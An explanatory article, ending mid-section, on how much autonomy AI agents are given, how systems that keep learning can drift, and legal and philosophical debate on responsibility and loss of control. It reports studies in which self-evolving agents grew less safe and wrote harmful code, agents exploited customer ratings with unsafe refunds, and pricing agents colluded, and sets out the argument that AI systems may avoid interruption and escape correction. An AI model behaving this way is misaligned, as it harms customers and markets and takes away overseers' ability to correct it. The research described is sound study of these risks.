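# Risks of giving AI systems too much autonomy, and the case for assessing each use

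## What it means to give an AI system autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system decides and acts without a person choosing or approving each step. A spelling checker that underlines a word has almost none, since the writer decides whether to change it. A program that reads a company's invoices, works out which are due and pays them has much more. Businesses and private users have been giving such programs more of their work, from writing code to answering customers, and researchers and governments disagree about how far they should go. Some fear this could lead to a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system whose actions they reject. Many also think no single answer fits all of AI, and that somebody should judge each use separately before it begins. Both views depend on what people hand over, and everyday words like "power"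 or "automation" conflate several different things.

### Models, agents and permissions

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. Most of the systems in this debate use large language models, which take in text and produce text. On its own, such a model can only answer. An AI agent is software built around a model. It plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. The model receives the goal and a list of the tools, then writes a request to use one of them, such as a search of a supplier database. The surrounding software runs the search and returns the result to the model, which writes its next request. This loop continues until the model reports that the task is finished, or a person or a preset limit stops it.

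IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's technology regulator for organisations that want to use agents, lists the other usual parts of an agent: written instructions that set out its role, a memory that stores information for later, logs of what it did, and controls. Controls include human approval, which requires a person to agree before the agent carries out a given action, and access controls, which set what the agent may see, use or change. Each thing an access control allows is a permission. An agent might have permission to read the supplier database but not to edit it, and to prepare a payment but not to send it. All its permissions together make up its authority.

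Several parties share the responsibility for these choices. The developer builds the system. The deployer puts it to use for a purpose and is responsible for that choice, so a hospital that lets an agent book appointments is a deployer even if nobody there wrote any of the code. The user is whoever gives the agent its task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) counts machines as users too, since one agent can send a request to another. For example, a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent becomes that agent's user.

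There is no settled definition of an AI agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The confusion has practical effects. Lassiter and Bent cite a study whose participants hesitated to give an agent any instructions because they could not tell how far it would go in carrying them out.

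### Capability, authority and autonomy

A purchasing clerk who has handled supply contracts for ten years is able to negotiate and sign one, but company rules reserve the signature for the head of department. The clerk has the capability (what a person or system is able to do) but lacks the authority. If the head lets the clerk sign contracts worth up to 5,000 dollars but reads every draft first, the clerk gains authority but almost no autonomy. When the head stops reading the drafts six months later, the clerk gains autonomy. The clerk's skill and the 5,000-dollar limit haven't changed, but the company's risk has, because the supplier may now notice a bad clause before the company does.

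A deployer can change an agent's capability, authority and autonomy separately. Swapping in a stronger model raises its capability without changing its permissions, adding a tool widens its authority, and switching off the approval step raises its autonomy.

An AI agent differs from the clerk in how its limits are enforced. A clerk who signs without authority knows the rule and risks losing the job. An agent's limit may be only a sentence in its instructions, so the agent can still do the forbidden thing if the model doesn't follow that sentence. The limit may instead be built into the payment system, which then rejects the agent's request. In its advice on one popular agent platform, IMDA recommends that organisations enforce human approval in the system where they can, since a model may "forget" a limit that exists only in its instructions.

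IMDA describes agents along two axes, autonomy and "action-space", and treats authority and capabilities as other names for action-space, the range of actions open to an agent given its tools and permissions. Merging the two does no harm when software enforces every limit, because the agent then cannot take actions it isn't permitted to take. But when some limits are only written down, an agent may be capable of more than it is authorized to do, and using one term for both obscures that difference.

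Automation is an older and wider idea than autonomy. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a person used to carry out. A lift that stops at the right floor without an attendant fits this definition, though it makes no decisions of its own. Autonomy concerns the choices that come up during a task and who makes them.

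Researchers who study agents mean different things by autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision about the extent to which an agent operates without its user. Lassiter and Bent define it as a capacity to operate without outside guidance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes it as a feature of each deployment that the model, the user and the product shape together. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of how programmers use agents, doesn't define autonomy but sorts agents by how long they run and how much people step in.

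The capacity view is the least useful for anyone deciding about a particular use, because it doesn't separate autonomy from capability. It would count a strong model as autonomous even in an office where the model can do nothing without its user's approval. The design and deployment views are compatible, since designers set the maximum autonomy a system can have and users decide how much of it to allow.

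### The main scales

Attempts to grade autonomy are decades older than today's agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, where an operator at the surface works a mechanical arm through murky water and a computer can take over stretches of the job. They described ten ways of dividing the work between the two. In the form that most people now quote, which dates from 2000, the scale runs roughly like this:

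1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
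10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Nearly all of this scale concerns how a single action is chosen and carried out, and from level 7 upwards the steps differ mainly in what the person is told afterwards. Critics also object that a single line from human control to computer control cannot represent devices that offer a lot of both. A camera that sets its own focus and exposure, for example, takes little control from the photographer, who still chooses the shot.

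Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Hospital software that takes scans and marks suspicious spots, but leaves diagnosis and treatment to the doctor, is highly automated in the first two functions and hardly automated in the last two, so one number from one to ten can't describe it accurately. The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, and it started from the premise that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it.

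Feng and colleagues grade the autonomy of whole tasks by the role left to the user. To show that the level is a choice, they keep the model, tools, computer, and request the same at every level. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- With the user as operator (level 1), the person plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code.
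- As a collaborator (level 2), the user edits a shared plan, splits the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- As a consultant (level 3), the user comments, answers questions and can pause the agent, but can no longer take over directly, and the agent does the planning and the work.
- As an approver (level 4), the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants consent to a consequential action.
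- As an observer (level 5), the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other means of influence.

The paper also outlines a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. The agent first attempts test tasks with no help, and then a person helps a little more in each round until it passes. This procedure fits poorly with the paper's definition. An agent whose makers let it run alone, but which fails without help, would score low because of its weak capability, even though nobody supervises it in use.

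The scales differ most visibly in how they treat human approval. On the ten-level scale, a machine that acts only with approval is in the middle, at level 5. Feng and colleagues place an agent with a human approver near the top, because it asks about a few important actions and decides everything else itself. IMDA, which reworks their roles into four, places an agent at the bottom if a person reviews its every action. So "a human approves its actions" can describe almost opposite arrangements, and the phrase means little without specifying which actions and how many. The top levels also differ, since a level-10 computer ignores people, while a human observer can still switch the agent off.

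None of these scales measures the harm an action can do, so a spam filter and a weapon could both be at level 8. Feng and colleagues also point out that, on their own scale, a level-4 agent carries similar risks to a level-5 agent if it needs only one easy click from the user to do what the level-5 agent does alone. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, however, have argued from their own scale that risk rises with autonomy.

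### Four test cases

The table places four systems on the two numbered scales. The placings follow from the definitions and some are open to dispute.

| System | Authority | Ten levels (1978) | User's role (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Switch the heating on and off | About 8 | Near observer |
| Robotaxi | Drive on public roads in a set area | About 7 | Observer |
| Coding agent that asks before each command | Whatever the user approves | 5 | Operator to approver |
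| Agent that may read everything and change nothing | Read all files | 8 for searching, 4 for repairs | Varies with the design |

A definition of autonomy that considers only the user's absence would make a thermostat highly autonomous, because it runs for months without anyone's approval. Yet the thermostat has nothing to decide, since the householder chose the temperature and the manufacturer chose the rule. Feng and colleagues accept this sort of result. They write that an agent that can only use a calculator may still have high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background, and they use a separate word, "agency", for its capacity to form an intention and act on it. IMDA would disagree, since it counts an agent that must follow a detailed procedure as less autonomous than one that uses its own judgement. "Autonomy" can therefore refer to how much a system is left to decide or to how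 far people are absent while it runs, and a system must rate high on both to be autonomous in the sense most people fear.

A robotaxi scores high on both scales. The passenger names a destination, and the car performs all four functions of the 2000 model, choosing its lane, its speed and when to brake. Its authority is narrower than its capability, because it could probably manage many streets outside the area where it is allowed to operate. The user-role scale leaves out the people who supervise the car. Operators of such services keep remote staff who can advise a car that gets stuck, but these staff are not users in the sense of Feng and colleagues because they did not order the ride.

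The coding agent's autonomy depends on who plans the work. A programmer who decides what to do next and has the agent suggest a command is an operator. If the agent instead writes a forty-step plan and the programmer clicks "yes" forty times, the agent has made nearly every important choice, and the approvals may do little more than slow it down. Both arrangements are a 5 on the ten-level scale, despite this difference.

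IMDA illustrates high autonomy with a small action-space using a read-only agent, which can search any file to diagnose a fault but cannot write to files or reach outside systems. It cannot delete a database, however badly it reasons. The restriction on outside systems is easy to overlook, but it is needed because an agent that can read confidential files and also fetch web pages can leak information in the requests it sends.

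### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, examines how much autonomy people accept, whereas the scales describe what designers could offer. The study drew on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where researchers could follow whole sessions, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from the interface through which other companies build Claude into their products. This sample covered thousands of customers but showed only one action at a time. Claude did most of the classifying because privacy rules kept staff from reading the records.

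Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. The longest turns changed much more. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, so Anthropic infers that better models cannot be the only cause. Anthropic also concludes that people give its models less autonomy than the models could handle, partly because the evaluation group METR rates them capable of hours-long tasks, though it concedes that METR's measure and turn length are not directly comparable.

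People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. It asks for approval of each action unless the user turns that off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets both trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that people step in at the right moments. None of the five most common reasons for interrupting was plainly about stopping a harmful action, and the largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or a correction. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic notes. Claude Code also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex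 tasks as on the simplest.

In the sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 0.8% of the calls, or 8,000 actions, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is probably too high because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none, although some customers may check results later, where Anthropic can't see it. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before they rely on it, so these patterns of oversight may not carry over to medicine or law.

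Anthropic's study scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, but the method has limits. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit without supervision scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, and the company could not tell whether any of the trades were real. Anthropic offers the scores for comparison only. It also uses the study to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. That position suits a company that sells agents, and data on users' habits cannot settle whether it is right.

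A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), measures who makes the decisions, which the length of a turn cannot show. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, separated planning (what to do, and what counts as done) from execution (which files to change, which commands to run), and credited each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each instruction led to around 10 actions, and sometimes more than 100. It led to about 16 when Claude did most of the planning, and about eight when the user kept control of execution.

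People who knew the subject of the task delegated more per instruction. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and an expert's to 12. Sessions that the classifier rated intermediate or better reached a verified success 28% to 33% of the time, against 15% for novices. For these users, delegating more of the execution went along with having a clear idea of what they wanted. The study covers only interactive sessions, with a person at the keyboard. The company says that the runs it left out are a substantial share of activity, and they are the ones in which the agent is most on its own.

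## Systems that keep learning after they are released

The scales of autonomy describe a system at one moment. A deployer who uses them to set a system's level assumes that it will behave much the same next month, but some systems won't. Learning after release means any lasting change in a system's behaviour that arises in use, through further training, stored memory or changes to its own code. The definition of an AI system in Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act allows for such learning, stating that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

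### What can change, and what does in 2026

A shop might use an AI agent to answer customers' questions and grant refunds. If the agent's model is frozen, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour) stay as they were when training ended, before release. The agent then treats a complaint on day 200 the same way as one on day 1, apart from the randomness in how language models choose words. Most chatbots and agents in 2026 run on frozen models. Developers improve them by issuing new versions, which may reach the shop without anyone there asking for them.

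An agent with lasting memory also runs on a frozen model, but it stores notes and feeds the relevant ones back to the model before later tasks. For example, a note that customers who got refunds left five-star reviews can influence the agent's later decisions, even though the model's weights stay the same. Such memory is now common. The large consumer chatbots store facts about their users, and coding agents keep notes on a project. People can at least read and delete these notes.

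Training a system further on data from its own use changes its weights. The shop's developer might collect customer ratings every night and adjust the model towards replies that scored well. Recommender systems on video and shopping sites have worked roughly this way for years. This is rarer among language models, but in 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor described doing it with the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It said it retrained the model based on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, and released new versions several times a day. More often, developers save conversations and use them to train a later version, which they can test before release.

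Finally, an agent may rewrite its own code or tools. The refund agent could write a small program to process refunds and use it from then on. Coding agents already commonly save scripts for reuse, but as far as the public evidence shows, agents that redesign their own software over many generations are still mostly research projects.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, put these changes into one formula. They write an agent as θ = (M, mem, T, W): its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the order of steps in which it works. After task number i, an update rule f produces the next version of the agent from the current one, the record τ of what it did, and the feedback r that it received:

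θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Designers usually look for the function f that gives the highest total performance over many tasks. That total does not include safety unless someone adds it.

### What an approval covers

An assessor who approves the refund agent has tested θ₀, but after 500 tasks the shop is running θ₅₀₀. The old test results are still some evidence about the new version, because it developed from the one tested, but how strong that evidence is depends on how far the agent has changed, which the old tests can't measure. Learning can change the agent without anyone deciding to change it, whereas its authority grows after approval only when someone decides to expand it, for example by connecting it to another database. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised a related concern about learning machines in 1960.

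Banks have had this problem even with models that do not learn after release. Their rules for managing model risk require an inventory that records each model's purpose, inputs, outputs and validation status. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) explain in *Recursive Governance* that these rules assume a model keeps the same weights and inputs until someone reports a change. But the provider of a language model can replace the weights on its own schedule, so a bank may be running a model that nobody there has validated while its records show no change. They propose a live inventory that blocks an agent when something it depends on fails a check. They have tried it only in a simulation with 17 invented agents, where one failure blocked exactly the six agents that depended on it.

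An AI system can also go out of date when another system it relies on is retrained. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that links several AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sets a more sensitive alarm for those the first system rated high-risk. The vendor then retrains the risk estimator on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The ward alarm now receives scores with a different spread from those it was tested on, so it may perform worse even though the alarm itself hasn't changed.

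### Tay and the price-setting programs

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like an American teenager, on Twitter. Tay could reply in public to anyone, no person approved its posts, and it adapted to the conversations it had. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline and apologised, saying it had tested Tay with varied groups of users but had not foreseen a coordinated effort to corrupt it. XiaoIce, Microsoft's similar chatbot in China, had about 40 million users at the time and had caused no comparable scandal.

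Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a weaker example of learning gone wrong than its fame suggests, because many of its worst posts repeated what users had typed and Microsoft never published how much the model had changed. Comparing Tay with XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot in China, is more informative, since it suggests that the people around an adaptive system can matter as much as its design.

Economists have cleaner evidence from simulations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) let pricing programs compete in an artificial market. Each program used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price in each situation. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, saw only recent prices, could not communicate, and were not instructed to cooperate. After hundreds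 of thousands of rounds, two competing programs typically settled on prices that earned them 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over ordinary competition.

High prices alone might have meant that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both returned to the old level. Human cartels use the same pattern of punishment and forgiveness to make undercutting unprofitable. The programs learned this pattern while running, so reading them beforehand would not have revealed it.

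A simulated market with two sellers is very different from a real one. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations. In places with just two competing stations, profit margins rose when both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The researchers couldn't see the software, so they inferred adoption from changes in each station's pricing pattern.

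Q-learning also often needs long training, and rivals may be able to exploit it, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Language models come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on these models compete, and the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions altered how high the prices went, and part of the cause was that the models were trying to avoid a price war. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods divided the market between them.

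The weights in the experiments by Fish and colleagues were frozen, but the agents carried the price history and their own notes from earlier rounds into each decision. Banning further training would therefore not have prevented the high prices, and testing one agent on its own would not have revealed them.

### Agents that became less safe as they improved

Shao and colleagues tested whether agents that improve themselves become less safe as they do so, an outcome they call "misevolution". They looked separately at changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow, and found that none of the four was safe.

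In one study, every AI system that had trained itself on tasks of its own making scored worse on standard safety tests than its original version. In a longer run of 200 training steps, with a test every ten steps, safety declined gradually. This happened even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. An agent that operates a computer at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but later stopped doing either.

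The memory experiment used a coding agent built on a large open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of real software bugs three times and drew strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with those strategies in its input. For the workflow experiment, they let an optimiser rearrange an agent's steps over 20 rounds to improve its programming, then gave it the same kind of request. They also tried a simple fix in each experiment. They told the memory agent to treat stored notes as reference only, and they added a safety reminder to the workflow step that chooses the final answer.

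| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After learning | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The optimised workflow made three attempts at each task and kept the best. This looked innocuous, but when the task was harmful, the attempt it kept tended to be the most complete, and so the most damaging.

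Another experiment on memory resembles the case of the shop's refund agent. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them, and tested seven leading models on them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the agents made an unsafe choice about 72% of the time, copying what had earned approval before at the user's expense. In one medical case, the agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Without the memories, no model made an unsafe choice. The researchers wrote these histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the 72% is not an estimate of how often real agents go wrong. But in a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent found the shortcut without a prepared history. It granted one unreasonable refund somewhere between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating,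 and then began to behave unsafely, so a monthly check before that round would have found nothing.

In the tool test, agents first did a harmless task, during which they could write a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe. The test had no comparison run in which agents wrote a new tool for the second task, so some of those failures may reflect generally careless programming rather than the reuse of an old tool.

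All of these results come from test environments and models from 2025 or earlier, and the workflow experiment began with an agent that refused barely a third of harmful requests. Part of the drop in the memory experiment may also come from filling the model's input with coding advice just before asking it for code. That would make the effect easier to reverse, but an agent in daily use would have the same notes in its input.

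### Who answers for what a machine has learned

If the shop's agent learns to give away money, or a hospital's system learns to miss sick patients, somebody has to bear the loss, and the people involved may all have plausible excuses. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes all of those excuses are good ones.

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and were able to choose otherwise.
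2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use, and the manufacturer answers when the machine departs from the manual.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, under the influence of surroundings that its maker can't predict. No manual can describe it fully.
4. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are the price of learning at all, and the maker can't remove them like faults in a casting.
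5. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it is faster than people or has information that they lack.
6. For some of its actions, then, nobody has enough control, and blaming anyone would be unjust.

Matthias illustrates this with a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him or her miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had altered its own settings since installation. Matthias considers it unrealistic for society to avoid such cases by giving up learning machines.

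The argument depends mostly on its third premise. The manufacturer could foresee that such lifts would sometimes strand people, and roughly how often, even though nobody could foresee that this lift would strand this passenger. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against error and so doesn't settle who is responsible. But we hold a drug company accountable if it conceals the rate of a side effect, even though it can't know which patients will suffer it. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning, though he calls this a different point. I think that responsibility closes a good part of the gap, because it concerns the earlier human decision to put the machine into service rather than what the machine did.

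Robert Sparrow accepted the gap and drew a stricter conclusion. In *Killer Robots* (2007) he considered weapons that choose their own targets. If one kills surrendering soldiers, the programmer can say that everyone knew the weapon would make its own choices, and the commander can say that he didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, since it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias ruled out giving up learning machines in general, but giving up one class of weapon is a much smaller sacrifice.

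Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that there is no gap because responsibility takes several forms. We can ask people to explain themselves, judge what an action reveals about them, or demand that they make amends, and when one of these doesn't fit a case, another usually does. On this view, a hospital may owe a patient an explanation and compensation for harm caused by what its software learned, even if no one on the staff deserves blame. This seems right about most everyday harms, but it is a weaker answer to Sparrow, who wants somebody to deserve punishment when a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it.

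A company that chooses to let a chatbot speak for it can be held responsible for what the chatbot says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, a man had bought tickets after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and nothing in it indicates that the chatbot had learned its mistake in use.

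Negligence may be harder to prove against a deployer whose system was accurate at first and drifted later. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, addresses part of this problem. It doesn't require the injured person to prove fault, and courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer covered by the directive will find Matthias's excuse hard to use.

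### Rules for systems that change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, lets a manufacturer seek approval for a device and for certain future changes to it at the same time, through a predetermined change control plan. Forbidding all changes after approval would leave known weaknesses in medical programs, and requiring a full new approval for every change might lead manufacturers to put off useful updates.

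According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. A change outside the plan may still need a new submission, and the guidance covers when it does (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

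Suppose a company sells software that marks possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software each year on images from new scanner models and release the new version only if, on a fixed set of test scans, it finds at least as many strokes as the old one and raises no more false alarms. Extending the software to brain tumours would fall outside the plan because it would change the intended use. This approach works well when a system learns in separate steps and each new version can be tested before it affects patients. It works poorly for an agent's memory, because a note stored in one conversation can affect the next one a minute later.

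The EU's AI Act follows similar logic for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These need a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. According to CERRE, a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, Recital 128 exempts changes to the algorithm and performance if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

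A CERRE paper, which had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, tests the definition of a substantial modification on a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. If the retailer also starts using the software to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, the modification is probably substantial. Retraining it on the last twelve months of applications may change its accuracy for different demographic groups, but is harder to classify. Lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes no code, is also harder to classify. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases.

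The allowance also gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can in the first assessment, because the changes it covers don't need a second one. CERRE notes this strategic choice and adds that changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. We don't yet know how strictly authorities will enforce those limits, because the duties for high-risk uses start only on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, systems already in service by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Owners who want to avoid the new duties therefore have a reason not to redesign old systems.

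Neither of the Act's tests would cover the hospital's ward alarm. The vendor had declared the risk estimator's update beforehand, so it would probably not count as a substantial modification, and nobody had modified the alarm. General-purpose agents pose a more basic difficulty. An assistant that a company licenses for all its staff has usually had no conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare it with. CERRE doubts that the present rules settle who becomes responsible for a high-risk system if such an assistant begins to rank job applicants as part of a wider task.

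## The argument that autonomous machines escape correction

Rules for systems that change depend on someone having time to examine a new version before it does much harm. Some researchers have doubted since the early days of computing that there will be time. They worry that a learning machine will act faster than its makers can judge it, and that it will pursue a goal its makers stated badly.

### Wiener and Samuel

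Norbert Wiener made this case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a December 1959 lecture that the journal *Science* printed the following May. He argued that people may eventually understand everything a machine does, but too late to act, like a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react. His main example was a checkers (draughts) program that scored each possible move on several weighted factors, such as the pieces it would win or lose. Now and then it stopped playing, went back over past games, and changed the weights to those that best fitted the games won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it.

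Wiener was also concerned that a machine might be given the wrong purpose. An automatic bottle factory set to maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games may learn to win on points in ways that sacrifice the nation's survival, if the rules of the game don't match what the nation wants. An off-switch doesn't help an owner who doesn't know when to press it, and Wiener compared such an owner to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but can't stand because he can't feel the position of his own limbs. He concluded that when a machine's actions are fast and irrevocable, people had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

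Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

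Samuel's own program fits this reply poorly. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) described starting it with a list of factors whose correct weights were "unknown and unspecified". He put in the rule for finding the weights, but the weights came from the games. He was right that nothing in the machine wanted to win. But the owner of the bottle factory goes bankrupt whether or not his machines have a will, so the reply doesn't answer Wiener's main point. With the phrase "subsidiary intentions", Samuel even concedes a step that later versions of the argument rely on, in which a system with one aim acquires others that serve it.

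Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later, when he drafted the comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981). He called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and objected to blaming the computer for human failings. The record up to then supported him, although the computers of 1981 had little authority to misuse.

### The modern argument in six premises

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, is among those who now make the argument. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that companies are heading towards general-purpose agents more capable than people, and that such agents could permanently escape human control. Their case comes down to six premises:

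1. People delegate to autonomous systems because it pays.
2. The goals that people state, or train a system towards, leave out things they care about.
3. Capable systems find routes to a goal that nobody foresaw.
4. A system can serve almost any goal better if it keeps its access, gains resources and avoids interruption.
5. People notice too late that something has gone wrong.
6. Some of the effects cannot be undone.

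Wiener stated most of these premises in 1960. The fourth premise changes the risk from people stopping a machine too late to the machine preventing them from stopping it.

### Whether people will hand over control

Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push companies and states to delegate to AI systems. Companies compete for profit and states for military advantage, and each may accept risks that it would refuse if its rivals also refused them. The researchers compare this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which two governments went to the brink of nuclear war for a strategic advantage.

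In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) dispute both how fast AI will change society and where that change will lead. They expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, and they reject the idea of AI as a separate species. In slides of the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from its use in products and from the slower process in which people adopt those products and adapt to them. A strong model can therefore exist long before businesses rely on it. If the effects take decades, people can find a system's faults in small jobs before they trust it with large ones, and they would never give the large ones to an agent that badly misread its instructions.

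The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that the effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make the technology normal. Some users also adopt AI faster than the average. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, the longest stretches of unsupervised work nearly doubled within a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that hospitals and courts will adopt AI slowly, even if software companies hand over their work much sooner. Their objection does make a sudden, economy-wide transfer of control less likely, which matters for the most extreme scenarios.

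### Whether goals go wrong

Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways a goal can fail. In misspecification, the goal itself has gaps, as when a shop rewards its refund agent for high customer ratings but leaves out the cost of the refunds. In misgeneralization, the system learns a different goal that happened to produce the right behaviour in training. If nearly every claim in training was honest, the agent may have learned to approve claims rather than judge them, and the shop will notice only when dishonest customers arrive. Bengio and colleagues compare stating goals to writing laws without loopholes, and doubt that anyone can formally define right conduct without listing every case.

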